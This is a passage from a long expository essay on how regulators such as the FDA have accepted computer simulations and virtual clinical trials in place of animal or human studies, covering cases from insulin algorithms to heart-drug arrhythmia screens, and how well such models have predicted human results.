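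If the September rule takes effect, the bill will mostly require what the FDA has already done, though it would still make the change harder for a later commissioner to reverse. Neither the rule nor the bill would make a weak simulation more acceptable.

### Insulin algorithms: a substitute for animal tests

An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. Every few minutes, an algorithm uses the sensor's reading to calculate how much insulin to give. Too much insulin can lower a patient's blood sugar so far that they lose consciousness, so researchers used to test new algorithms on animals first.

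In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials. *In silico clinical trials for pediatric orphan diseases* (Carlier, Vasilevich and colleagues, 2018) cites it as an example of a model that regulators have come to trust. The simulator was used to judge whether an algorithm was safe enough to try on people under medical supervision, and did not have to show that the algorithm would work in daily life.

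The simulator contained 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). Much of the data came from 204 people without diabetes, who ate a meal containing chemical tracers so that researchers could tell the meal's glucose apart from glucose released by the liver. The developers then changed the parameters to represent people who make no insulin. Before the FDA accepted the simulator, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues checked that insulin lowered the virtual patients' glucose by realistic amounts, and compared simulated glucose readings with those from clinical studies of children and adults.

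Human trials followed almost immediately. In one of the first, 20 adults in the United States, Italy and France spent one night in hospital managing their insulin as usual and another under the algorithm's control. Episodes of low blood sugar fell from 23 to 5. This was stronger evidence for the algorithm than for the simulator, because an algorithm can work well in people even if the model used to test it predicted their glucose badly.

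Later work tested the simulator more directly and led its developers to revise it. The 2008 version didn't fully represent the body's response to low blood sugar, including its release of glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. The developers added this response in 2013. In 2014 they compared the new version's glucose levels with those of 24 patients after 96 meals, and the usual clinical measures agreed well. In 2018 they let insulin sensitivity change over the day so that the simulator could represent several meals in a row.

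The FDA had therefore accepted a simulator that was weakest on low blood sugar, the harm that most needed watching. This was still reasonable, because staff in the early trials measured blood sugar frequently and could correct a low reading with glucose within minutes. Researchers also had to run much longer trials before patients could buy a system. The trial of Control-IQ, a commercial system that grew out of the Virginia research, had 168 participants and lasted six months. Users' glucose was in the target range 71% of the time, up from 61% before the trial, while the control group's hardly changed.

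### Pacemaker leads in MRI scanners

A pacemaker lead can act as an antenna inside an MRI scanner. The scanner's radio waves drive a current along the wire, and the current heats the tissue at the tip. If the heat damages this tissue, the pacemaker may need a higher voltage to make the heart beat, or may fail to make it beat at all.

Engineers can divide the lead into short segments and estimate the heating as

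heating = c · |Σ Sᵢ·Eᵢ|²

where Eᵢ is the electric field along segment i, Sᵢ is how strongly a field at that segment affects the tip, and c is a constant. They measure S on the real lead in a laboratory and calculate E with whole-body models. The contributions can reinforce or cancel one another. If two halves of a lead contribute 3 units each and the fields are in step, the heating is 6² = 36 times c. If they are exactly out of step, it is zero. Two patients with the same lead can therefore face very different risks, depending on their build, the path of the wire and their position in the scanner.

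A human trial can only cover a few of these combinations. Medtronic's Revo MRI, the first pacemaker system that the FDA approved for use in MRI scanners, went through a randomised trial of 464 patients. None of the 211 who had scans for the trial suffered a complication from them. But a true risk of 1.4% would still leave about a 5% chance of seeing no complications among 211 people. To rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would have had to scan about 30,000 people without a complication.

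Carlier and colleagues cite a framework by Bruce Wilkoff and colleagues that uses simulation to evaluate the heating hazard across many possible combinations of patient, lead and scan. The model replaced a trial that would have been impractically large, while the smaller trial still checked whether the complete system worked in people. The FDA's 2011 approval excluded scans centred on the chest. Medtronic obtained approval for whole-body scanning with a later system, after another human trial.

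This case suited modelling because engineers can check the predicted heating with the gel test described earlier. Estimating how much heating would impair pacing was harder, and Medtronic used animal experiments to help.

### Drug interactions on a label

Some medicines block the liver enzymes that break down other drugs, which can leave far more of those drugs in a patient's blood than the doctor intended. Companies test the most important interactions in volunteers, but a drug might interact with dozens of others, and testing every combination would be slow and expensive. The FDA therefore sometimes accepts predictions from the PBPK models described earlier, which simulate how a drug moves through the organs.

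The cancer drug ibrutinib, which the FDA approved in 2013, is an example. An enzyme called CYP3A breaks down most of it. Volunteers who also took ketoconazole, a strong CYP3A blocker, had 24 times the normal exposure, meaning the total amount of drug in the blood over time. In another trial, rifampin, which makes the body produce more of the enzyme, reduced exposure more than tenfold. The remaining question was how much to lower the dose for patients taking a moderate blocker, such as the antibiotic erythromycin.

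A simplified formula shows why the two extremes helped. If the enzyme normally clears a share f of the drug, and a blocker leaves a fraction a of its activity, exposure rises by a factor of

R = 1/(f·a + 1 − f)

A complete block means a = 0, so R = 1/(1 − f). If f = 0.96, exposure rises 25-fold, close to what happened with ketoconazole, and a moderate blocker that leaves 15% of the activity would raise it 5.4-fold. If f were 0.98 instead, a complete block would raise exposure 50-fold, but the moderate blocker would raise it only 6.0-fold. The ketoconazole trial therefore gave a precise enough value of f for the new prediction, and most of the remaining uncertainty concerned a. The actual PBPK model also included the breakdown of ibrutinib in the gut.

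The model predicted that moderate blockers would raise exposure at least fivefold. The original label's instruction to reduce the dose from 420 or 560 mg to 140 mg was based on this prediction instead of a human trial. When researchers later gave patients ibrutinib with erythromycin, exposure rose only about threefold. In the simplified formula, this corresponds to a blocker that leaves 30% of the enzyme's activity instead of 15%.

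The error made side effects less likely, but it could have made the treatment less effective. A patient who takes 140 mg and has a threefold rise in exposure gets the equivalent of a 420 mg dose, which is a quarter less than intended if the normal dose is 560 mg. Later labels raised the reduced dose to 280 mg. The case shows that regulators don't need a very accurate prediction when there is a cautious way to act on it.

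### A generic pain-relief gel

To sell a generic drug, a company has to show that its product is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it delivers the active ingredient to the place where it acts at about the same rate and to the same extent. The company doesn't have to prove again that the drug works. For a tablet, researchers usually give both versions to volunteers and compare blood levels. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two levels must fall between 80% and 125%.

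Diclofenac gel is harder to test because patients rub it on a painful joint and it acts mainly on the tissue underneath. Two gels could deliver the same total amount to the blood while one delivered less to the joint. The FDA therefore normally recommended two human studies, one comparing blood levels and another comparing pain relief in patients with knee arthritis. The pain study can need hundreds of patients because pain scores vary widely and many people improve on a placebo.

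In 2019 the FDA approved a generic 1% diclofenac gel without a clinical trial that measured pain. Tsakalozou, Babiskin and Zhao, who worked at the FDA, described the decision in a 2021 paper on PBPK modelling and generic drugs. Instead of running the trial, the company used a model of the skin and body to predict how much diclofenac the generic and brand-name gels would deliver to the site of action in virtual patients. It also submitted a blood-level study in people and laboratory evidence that the two gels had similar ingredients and physical properties. All of this other evidence still had to support the conclusion that the gels were equivalent.

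Researchers can choose the cohort size in a virtual bioequivalence study, so they could turn a fail into a pass by simulating more patients. Suppose a generic delivers 85% as much as the original, and repeated measurements in the same person vary by about 30%. A human study with 30 volunteers who try both products would give an interval of roughly 75% to 97% and fail. A simulation with 3,000 virtual patients and the same variation would give 84% to 86% and pass. The larger cohort also would not correct a model that overestimated the generic's delivery. The evidence that the two gels were physically alike was therefore important, because it made a large difference in delivery unlikely.

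### A longer gap between infusions

Pembrolizumab is an antibody that helps the immune system attack cancer. Patients originally received it every three weeks, and its maker, Merck, wanted to offer twice the dose every six weeks to halve their visits. The higher peak in drug level after each infusion might cause more side effects, and the lower level before the next one might weaken the treatment.

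The table uses a basic calculation to show roughly how large the change is. It assumes a 75 kg patient who receives each dose quickly, and a drug that spreads through 6 litres and has a half-life of 22 days. These are typical values and don't come from Merck's model, which was more detailed and included differences between patients. Levels are in milligrams per litre, after repeated doses.

| Schedule | Lowest level | Average level | Highest level |
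|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg/kg every three weeks | 27 | 38 | 52 |
| 200 mg every three weeks | 36 | 50 | 69 |
| 400 mg every six weeks | 24 | 50 | 91 |
| 10 mg/kg every two weeks | 225 | 283 | 350 |

Doubling both the dose and the interval leaves the average drug level unchanged but raises the peak and lowers the trough by about a third each. Patients in earlier trials had already received all the other schedules in the table, and the much higher dose of 10 mg/kg had produced similar benefits and side effects to 2 mg/kg. The new peak was far below levels that people had tolerated. The new trough was slightly below that of the lowest schedule in this calculation.

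The FDA declined Merck's application in February 2020 but granted accelerated approval in April. Accelerated approval lets a company market a treatment while it gathers confirmatory evidence. The FDA relied mainly on the model and on what earlier patients had shown about the relation between drug levels and outcomes, rather than on a large trial comparing the two schedules. Early data from melanoma patients on the new schedule supported the decision. Tumours shrank substantially in 39% of the first 44 patients, with a confidence interval from 24% to 55%. Data from so few patients could show a very large loss of benefit but not a modest one.

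### How Europe compares

The European Commission approved the six-week schedule in March 2019, a year before the FDA, on the basis of modelling and simulation, so European regulators are not always more cautious about such evidence. Companies can also use PBPK models in European applications. Under EMA's 2018 guideline on reporting these models, companies must give more proof that the software suits its purpose when a regulatory decision depends heavily on the result.

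The EU's 2017 device regulation explicitly mentions modelling research whose validity has already been demonstrated. Private certification organisations called notified bodies assess most higher-risk devices, so manufacturers don't deal with a single central reviewer like the FDA. EU law also requires researchers to use an alternative to an animal test where EU legislation recognises one. As in the United States, recognition usually applies to a particular use. For example, EMA has accepted prognostic scores for certain trials.

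### How narrow the gaps were

Of the five models, only the insulin simulator replaced animal testing, which the 2022 Act and the 2026 rule address. The other four mainly replaced human studies, because data from people had already provided much of the answer.

| Accepted use | What researchers already knew from people | What the model added | What could still expose an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin algorithms | How glucose and insulin behave after meals | How a new algorithm would act on many patients | Closely supervised hospital trials |
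| MRI lead heating | That scans caused no complications in a trial | The risk in rare combinations of body, lead and scan | Checks of the pacemaker after scans |
| Ibrutinib labelling | The effects of a strong blocker and a drug that boosts the enzyme | The effects of moderate blockers | A later interaction trial |
| Diclofenac gel | That the original works and both gels give similar blood levels | Delivery to the site of action | Reports from patients and doctors |
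| Pembrolizumab schedule | Outcomes at lower and much higher doses | Drug levels on a new schedule | A trial of the new schedule |

For ibrutinib and pembrolizumab, the models mostly interpolated between conditions already observed. The gel model extrapolated somewhat further, from blood to tissue that nobody had sampled, but the two products were almost the same. The lead model covered combinations that no trial had included, but engineers could check its physics in bench tests. The insulin simulator tested the least familiar treatment, since nobody had tried the algorithms on people. But insulin was a familiar drug with a known antidote, and the FDA used the simulation only to decide whether a small supervised trial could begin.

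This pattern fits the FDA's general description of modelling as a complement to bench, animal and clinical evidence. But these cases are famous because regulators accepted the models. To estimate how often the FDA rejects simulations, we would also need the cases where it did.

The gap is wider in the virtual trial that Carlier and colleagues ran themselves. It tested a protein that stimulates bone growth as a treatment for a rare childhood disease in which a broken shinbone fails to heal. The FDA had warned against using such proteins in patients whose skeletons are still growing, and the results in children were mixed. Carlier and colleagues simulated 200 subjects with and without the protein. On average, the protein reduced the severity of the disease. 47 subjects responded well and 6 got worse.

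The six virtual subjects who got worse suggest that the treatment could harm some children, but the simulation is weak evidence about how many. The model represented bone healing in mice because human data were lacking. Carlier and colleagues also drew the parameter values evenly from their ranges, so 3% of the virtual subjects getting worse doesn't mean that 3% of children would. They present the study as investigative and call for further research to confirm the groups. A regulator who relied on it to approve treatment would have to trust that the mouse model applies to children, that patients vary as assumed and that the protein has the predicted effect.

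The first edits to an emulated brain would resemble this case more than the pembrolizumab one. Nobody would have seen what a slightly weaker or stronger version of the edit does to a whole emulation, so a partial model would have nothing to interpolate between. If emulations had already run with the same connections weakened by 5% and by 20%, and had reported no distress at either level, a model's prediction for 10% would deserve more trust, but getting those reports would require testing the edits on whole emulations first.

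## How well virtual trials have predicted human results

Regulators can accept a model whose predictions are inaccurate. The ibrutinib model, for example, influenced a drug label but overestimated a drug interaction by about two thirds. Researchers have to compare virtual trials' predictions with results in people to judge how often they are right, and how strongly a match supports a model depends on what the modellers already knew.

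A match between a virtual trial and human data is weakest as evidence when the modellers adjusted the model until it reproduced those data. Reproducing a finished trial without fitting the model to its results is better evidence, although the modellers usually know the answer and can stop adjusting the model once they reach it. It is harder to predict how patients would respond to a different protocol, or how a drug not used to build the model will act. The best evidence is a forecast recorded before the human result is known. Such forecasts are rare, and most of the well-known successes are reproductions of finished trials.

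### Two finished trials, reproduced

VICTRE copied a human trial, completed in 2016, of a Siemens breast scanner. In that trial, 326 women had both ordinary mammography and tomosynthesis, and 31 radiologists read the images. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) compares the human trial's results with those from VICTRE's 2,986 artificial patients and 30 computational readers. The table gives accuracy as the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

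| | Virtual trial | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography, all lesions | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| Tomosynthesis, all lesions | 0.960 | 0.861 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | +0.059 | +0.043 |
| Gain for masses | +0.090 | +0.065 |
| Gain for microcalcifications | +0.027 | −0.047 |

The virtual and human trials agree well on the main result. Their overall gains differ by 0.016, which is less than the standard error of that difference (0.018). The virtual readers were too accurate with both techniques, by 0.08 and 0.10, but most of this error cancelled when Badano and colleagues subtracted one technique's accuracy from the other's. One likely reason is that the program was given the exact location to check, whereas radiologists have to search the whole image.

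The two trials' results for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, point in opposite directions. The human trial had only 29 calcified lesions, so its estimate is rough (95% interval about −0.110 to +0.016), but the virtual result still falls outside that interval. Badano and colleagues call the trials consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with microcalcifications in both. They also suggest that specks looked sharper in the simulation because virtual patients don't move. If that explains the difference, the human trial is the better guide to what happens in a clinic.

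Before the trial, the team tuned the lesions until mammography performed about as well as in published studies, so mammography's accuracy was partly an input. The team avoided looking at tomosynthesis results while doing so, which makes the gain from tomosynthesis a fairer test of the virtual trial.

FD-PASS, the virtual trial of mesh tubes (flow diverters) for bulges in brain arteries (aneurysms), also reproduced the main result of the human trials. Sarrami-Foroushani, Lassila and colleagues (2021), in *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights*, took 82 aneurysm shapes from scans of patients who had never received a flow diverter. They simulated each shape twice, once with normal and once with high blood pressure. By the 35% rule, the device succeeded in 83% of the cases with normal pressure and 67% of those with high pressure, or 75% overall. About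 half the patients in the three human trials had high blood pressure, so the 75% figure is the natural one to compare with their results.

However, the agreement is weaker when aneurysm size is taken into account.

| | Average aneurysm size | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
| PUFS (human) | 18.2 mm | 74% at six months, 87% at one year |
| ASPIRe (human) | 14.5 mm | 75% at about eight months |
| PREMIER (human) | 5.0 mm | 77% at one year |
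| FD-PASS, all cases | 9.1 mm | 75% |
| FD-PASS, over 10 mm | 13.6 mm | 62% |
| FD-PASS, under 10 mm | 6.9 mm | 81% |

The simulation predicts that the device will fail about twice as often in large aneurysms as in small ones. In the human trials, the patients with the largest aneurysms did at least as well after a year as those with the smallest. This difference might arise because nearly all PUFS patients received more than one device, while every virtual patient received only one. But Sarrami-Foroushani and colleagues argue that the number of devices matters little if the mesh covers enough of the aneurysm's opening.

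The overall rate was also easy to predict. Human results in the first year ranged from 74% to 87%, and anyone who had read earlier studies could have guessed 75% without a simulation. The 35% threshold came from just 12 aneurysms, although two other rules gave similar rates of 78% and 83%. None of these rules includes time, so they cannot explain why the share of closed aneurysms in PUFS rose to 95% after five years.

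The subgroup predictions are more informative because an average from earlier studies would not supply them. Among simulated cases with normal blood pressure, the device succeeded in 71% of aneurysms with a branch artery and 92% of those without one. Other clinical studies had also found that branch arteries make failure more likely. The three human trials didn't report whether high blood pressure had the effect FD-PASS predicted, so their results don't test that prediction.

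Other reproductions have been less successful. The multiple sclerosis simulation described earlier predicted about twice the real benefit of natalizumab.

### Predicting a different protocol

Chase and colleagues ran a more demanding test with data from Glucontrol, a randomised trial in intensive care. At a hospital in Liège, doctors aimed for blood sugar of 4.4 to 6.1 mmol/L in one group (protocol A) and 7.8 to 10 mmol/L in the other (protocol B). Chase and colleagues had built their model in New Zealand, without data from the 211 Belgian patients they could use in the test.

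They made a virtual copy of each patient and ran two comparisons. In the first, each copy followed the same protocol as its patient, A or B. In the second, each copy followed the other protocol. If a patient's hourly insulin sensitivity doesn't depend on the treatment, copies switched to a protocol should give results like those of the real patients on it. The table shows medians per patient from runs in which the virtual staff measured blood sugar as often as the protocol required.

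| | Real patients | Copies of the same patients | Copies of the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A: blood sugar (mmol/L) | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Protocol A: insulin (units per hour) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Protocol B: blood sugar (mmol/L) | 8.3 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Protocol B: insulin (units per hour) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Chase and colleagues report that the virtual results were within 1 to 10% of the clinical data, which is true for blood sugar but not for insulin. The switched copies needed about three times as much insulin as real patients under protocol A, and about a third as much under protocol B.

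Blood sugar is easier to predict than insulin dose because the protocol corrects it. Under Protocol A, staff keep increasing the insulin while blood sugar is above 6.1. Suppose a real patient needs 2 units an hour to reach 6, but a faulty model makes the virtual copy need 4. The protocol will raise the copy's dose to 4 units, and both will end up near 6. Their blood sugar will match even though the model is wrong by a factor of two, and only the insulin dose will show the error.

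Chase and colleagues give two reasons for the difference under protocol A. The B patients had received 2.6 times as much carbohydrate, and their virtual copies kept that same intake. The real staff also took only about half the measurements the protocol called for. After allowing for the missed measurements, they estimate that the copies needed 2.4 times as much insulin, roughly in line with the extra carbohydrate. The explanation is reasonable, but they worked it out after seeing the mismatch. A cleaner test would compare groups that received the same amount of carbohydrate.

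Even if virtual trials had predicted blood sugar perfectly, a protocol for tight control could have hit its target and still increased deaths. In 2009 NICE-SUGAR, a trial of about 6,100 people in intensive care, found that 27.5% of those under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% under looser control.

### Drugs that disturb the heartbeat

The most thorough tests of prediction concern torsade de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal heart rhythm that some drugs can cause. With each beat, sodium and calcium flow into a heart cell, and then potassium flows out, which resets the cell. Many of the drugs that cause torsade block a potassium channel called hERG, so the cell resets late and may misfire before the next beat.

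Drug companies therefore check whether a new drug blocks hERG and whether it lengthens the QT interval, the part of the heart's electrical trace that reflects this resetting. *Drug‐induced shortening of the electromechanical window is an effective biomarker* says these checks have kept new drugs of this kind off the market but may also have stopped valuable ones. Verapamil, for example, blocks hERG, but it also blocks calcium channels, which offsets the effect, and it has no established link to the dangerous rhythm. A computer model can combine a drug's effects on several channels and estimate the net result.

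In *Human In Silico Drug Trials Demonstrate Higher Accuracy than Animal Models*, Passini, Britton and colleagues (2017) made 1,213 virtual human heart cells. They varied the strength of nine channels and pumps from zero to twice the normal value and kept the cells that still beat normally. They tested 62 drugs at up to 100 times the highest concentration expected in treatment, and classed a drug as risky if any cell failed to reset properly.

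The method flagged 32 of the 37 drugs with a known, possible or conditional risk and cleared 23 of the 25 others, so it was right for 55 of 62, or 89%. It flagged all 24 drugs in the highest risk class. The five it missed included the antipsychotic clozapine and the antidepressant paroxetine. The two false alarms, lidocaine and mexiletine, were flagged only at 100 times the normal concentration.

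When Passini and colleagues replaced the varied cells with one average cell, the same rule caught only 17% of the high-risk drugs. Among the varied cells, those with weak potassium currents and strong calcium currents were the most likely to fail, and heart failure causes similar changes in real patients. A screen that tested an edit on only one typical brain model could similarly miss harms to less typical brains.

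Passini and colleagues also ranked the drugs with a score:

score = Σ wᵢ·fᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of cells that fail at i times the normal concentration, for i = 1, 10, 30 and 100. The weight wᵢ is 1/i, so failures at low concentrations count most. A drug that makes half the cells fail at every concentration scores 0.5, while a drug that makes half fail only at 100 times normal scores about 0.004.

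The results depend on the highest concentration tested. Raising it flags more of the dangerous drugs but also more of the safe ones. Passini and colleagues report results for limits of 30 and 100 times the normal concentration, and their headline figure uses 100. They already knew every drug's risk class, so it is hard to say how well the method would have done if they had chosen the limit in advance.

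The Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), an international project that includes the FDA, dealt with this problem more carefully. Experts sorted 28 drugs into high, intermediate and low risk. Modellers used 12 of them to build the model and set its thresholds, then froze both. The project's steering committee also fixed the pass marks before the team tested the model on the other 16. *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

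The model calculates the net charge that the main currents carry during a heartbeat, averaged over drug concentrations from one to four times the normal maximum. A lower value means a higher risk. Li and colleagues tested the model with two sets of laboratory measurements, one from manual equipment and one partly from automated equipment. The probability that the model ranked a high- or intermediate-risk drug as more dangerous than a low-risk one was 0.89 with the manual data and 0.98 with the partly automated data. The threshold for excellent performance was about 0.9.

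At the threshold between low and intermediate risk, simulations using the manual data typically caught 10 of the 11 riskier drugs and cleared 4 of the 5 low-risk ones. With the partly automated data, they typically caught 9 of 11 and cleared 5 of 5. These are good results, but 16 drugs are too few to measure performance precisely. Catching 10 of 11 is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 59% to nearly 100%, and clearing 4 of 5 is compatible with a true specificity from about 28% to nearly 100%.

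The pass mark for good classification was a likelihood ratio of about 5, meaning that a drug in a given class should be about five times as likely to get that class's label as a drug outside it. One ratio was 4.5 and another, which measured the avoidance of wrong labels, was 3.7. Li and colleagues describe all the ratios as above the mark or very close to it, although 3.7 is about a quarter below it.

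Some mistakes came from the laboratory data rather than the heart model. The model overestimated the risk of metoprolol, a low-risk blood pressure drug, with the manual data but classified it correctly with the partly automated data. The manual measurements had apparently underestimated how strongly the drug blocks a sodium current, an effect that offsets hERG block. Li and colleagues found similar discrepancies for other drugs and expect standardised measurements to improve the predictions.

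### How animal tests compare

Passini and colleagues compare their 89% accuracy with 75% for 64 compounds tested in isolated rabbit hearts. The two sets of drugs were different, so some of the gap may reflect which drugs each team chose. Even if the sets were comparable random samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.5 to 27 percentage points. A later study, *Cross clinical-experimental-computational qualification of in silico drug trials*, also reports better predictions from simulated human cells than from rabbit experiments. It suggests that human data give the simulations an advantage, which is plausible because rabbit and human heart cells have different balances of currents.

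Animal tests are informative about harm in general, but far from reliable. *Concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals in humans and in animals* (Olson et al., 2000) covered 150 drugs that had harmed people in trials. Animal studies had shown a related harm for 71% of the human toxicities when they used both rodents and other species, and for 43% with rodents alone. Because all the drugs had harmed people, these figures don't show how often animal tests wrongly flag safe drugs as harmful.

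*Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials* (Monticello et al., 2017) compared animal results with the first human trials of 182 drugs. When animals showed a given type of harm, people showed it 43% of the time, and when animals didn't, people were free of it 86% of the time. These figures may understate how well animal tests predict harm, because doctors use the animal results to choose doses that avoid it. The drugs that did worst in animals also never reached people, so nobody can check whether they would have harmed people.

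The arrhythmia models therefore look more accurate than animal tests, but they predict only one kind of harm, through ion channels that researchers had already identified and measured. A rat or dog has a liver, kidneys, hormones and an immune system, so it can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. To replace animals entirely, modellers would need either a model of every important harm or some other way to detect the unexpected ones.

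### Forecasts before the result

Some forecasts, such as the one for ibrutinib, came before the human data. Chase and colleagues also used virtual patients to design an insulin protocol called SPRINT before their hospital in Christchurch adopted it, and they report that the clinical results agreed very closely with the simulations. But the simulations were based on data from the same unit. The agreement therefore shows that the model could predict the results of a new protocol with similar patients and staff, which is easier than predicting the results at another hospital.

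Novadiscovery, a French company that sells trial-simulation software, forecast the outcome of FLAURA2, a large trial run by AstraZeneca, before AstraZeneca presented the results in September 2023. The trial gave 557 people with a common genetic form of lung cancer either osimertinib alone or osimertinib with chemotherapy. The combination held the cancer back for a median of 25.5 months, compared with 16.7 months for osimertinib alone. At any given time, patients on the combination were getting worse at 0.62 times the rate of those on osimertinib alone.

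Predicting which treatment would work better was not difficult. In two earlier trials, adding chemotherapy to gefitinib, an older drug of the same type, had roughly halved the rate at which patients got worse. AstraZeneca also announced in May 2023 that the combination had succeeded, four months before it released the numbers. A forecast made before the announcement would test whether a model can predict which treatment is better, while one made between the announcement and the release could test only its estimate of the size of the benefit. In either case, the fair comparison is with what an oncologist would have predicted from the gefitinib trials.

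One correct forecast is also weak evidence of a method's general accuracy. More than half of drugs that enter phase 3 go on to the next step, so someone who always predicted success would often be right. If 60% of trials succeed, that person has an 8% chance of being right five times in a row. In a convincing test, the modellers would deposit a series of forecasts, with numerical ranges, with an outside body before any results are public. That body would score every forecast and compare the scores with those of a simple rule. The test would also need to include trials that fail, since a screen for harm has to detect bad treatments.

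### Drugs discovered by computer

Supporters of simulation sometimes point to the success of drugs that companies found or designed with artificial intelligence. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted the results up to the end of 2023. The comparison column uses 2011 to 2020 figures from BIO, an industry group.

| | AI-discovered drugs | 95% interval | All drugs |
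|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | 29% |

The gain so far is mostly in safety, the main concern of phase 1, rather than efficacy. The phase 2 success rate is close to the historical one, but it is based on only ten drugs, so the true rate could easily be higher or lower. If the true rate matches the historical one, the share of drugs that get through both phases would still rise from about 15% to 25%.

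BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 shows the difference between the two phases. In 2023 the company reported that patients tolerated it well but that it didn't reduce their itching or inflammation. But in late 2025 Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with physics-based software, had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials.

These results support computational chemistry more than they support virtual trials. The software helped to choose a molecule, which people can do well without simulating patients. Companies may also have started with easier targets, or dropped fewer drugs after phase 1 because investors wanted to see progress. The lesson for a screen on partial brain models is that success at avoiding obvious harm doesn't imply success at producing the intended benefit.

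### Harm outside the intended pathway

Torcetrapib changed cholesterol levels as its designers intended, but it also increased deaths. Pfizer developed it to block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL, the "good" form. In a trial of about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease, everyone took a statin and half also took torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reports that after a year the drug had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%. But 93 people died in the torcetrapib group, compared with 59 in the other, and Pfizer stopped the trial ahead of schedule in December 2006.

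Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These effects didn't come from blocking CETP. Forrest and colleagues reported in 2008 that torcetrapib raised blood pressure even in ordinary mice and rats, which lack CETP, and that another CETP blocker did not. Researchers still don't know how many of the deaths these effects caused.

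A virtual trial based on a model of cholesterol could have predicted the drug's effects on HDL and LDL perfectly. If it had then estimated heart attacks from those changes, using the relationship seen in earlier patients, it would have forecast fewer deaths. It could have shown the problem only if someone had known that the drug affected aldosterone and included that in the model.

In 2009 and 2010, teams that included the computational biologist Philip Bourne used protein structures and a model of kidney metabolism to suggest how torcetrapib might raise blood pressure. Their work shows that computers can search for a drug's unintended targets, but they already knew which drug had failed and which side effect to explain. To show that the method could have prevented the deaths, they would need to run it on many drugs with unknown side effects and count how often it raised false alarms.

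A brain edit could fail in the same way if it reduced anxiety exactly as a model of the amygdala predicted but disturbed sleep through a region the model left out.

### How much the published record flatters the method

Testing on finished trials gives modellers many chances to find a match, because they can choose which trial to copy, which endpoint to use and which version of the model to report. Suppose a model with no predictive skill has a 40% chance of agreeing with a human trial on any one endpoint. If its developers try three independent endpoints, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Arrhythmia researchers have many endpoints to choose from, and *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* lists several, including net charge, abnormal resetting and combinations fed to a machine-learning classifier. CiPA's frozen model is more persuasive than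 most because its developers gave up these choices before the final test.

The successes of Passini and colleagues and the CiPA team are less independent than they look, because both teams started from the same model of a human heart cell and tested many of the same well-studied drugs. Both also erred on clozapine, which Passini's method missed and CiPA's model underrated when it used the partly automated data. Both models could be wrong about a new drug that acts through an unfamiliar mechanism. One good test on new drugs would add more evidence than ten more studies that used the same heart-cell model and the same drugs.

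Selective publication can do even more damage. Suppose modellers try to reproduce 50 trials and succeed with 20, a true success rate of 40%. If they publish 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, the literature will contain 18 successes and 6 failures, an apparent success rate of 75%. Nobody knows the real figures for virtual trials because modellers, unlike researchers running most human trials, rarely have to register a simulation before running it.

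The virtual trials that are published are also hard for outsiders to check. Chen and colleagues found that only 18 of the 76 drug articles they examined (24%) came with open-source code and 20% made their simulated data public. But VICTRE's developers released all their code and data, so other teams can change the assumptions about lesions or readers and see whether tomosynthesis still performs better.

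In their 2018 review, Chase and colleagues suggest that validated virtual trials could eliminate some phase 2 and 3 trials or reduce their number. Reducing the number seems realistic where a model has passed tests on new cases and the question is similar to those tested. Eliminating trials of a new kind of treatment would be much harder to justify. The published predictions include errors as large as those for ibrutinib and natalizumab, and many of the worst failures were probably never published.

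## Predictions about treatments for the brain

Virtual trials of stents and heart drugs predict outcomes that an instrument can measure, such as a cracked wire or a heart cell that resets late. Trials of psychiatric drugs usually rely on a rating instead. In schizophrenia this is often the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS). A clinician interviews the patient and scores 30 symptoms, such as hallucinations and emotional withdrawal, from 1 to 7, so the total runs from 30 to 210. Two clinicians may score the same patient differently, and a patient who hopes the drug is working may describe a better week than he had. A model of neurons has to predict this score even though the drug is only one of the things that affect it.

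Patients given placebos also improve, by amounts that vary a lot between trials. *Blinded Prospective Evaluation of Computer-Based Mechanistic Schizophrenia Disease Model* (Geerts, Spiros and colleagues, 2012) describes two trials in which the placebo groups improved by 6.4 and 14.5 PANSS points on average. The 8-point difference between these groups is about two thirds of the drug's advantage over placebo in the second trial.

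Even without placebo responses, the path from cells to symptoms would be hard to model. Cardiologists know which currents reset a heart cell and what can happen if it resets late. In schizophrenia, researchers have found many cellular abnormalities but no convincing chain of causes from these to particular symptoms, as Siekmeier and vanMaanen (2013) point out in *Development of Antipsychotic Medications with Novel Mechanisms of Action*. Most antipsychotic drugs block the D2 receptor, a protein through which neurons respond to dopamine. But when Geerts and colleagues compared 43 combinations of drug and dose, the share of D2 receptors occupied explained only 18% of the variation in average improvement.

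### A blinded forecast for two schizophrenia drugs

Geerts and colleagues built a model to explain more of that variation, then used it to forecast trial results for two experimental drugs. The trials had already collected their data, but nobody had published the results or shown them to the modellers.

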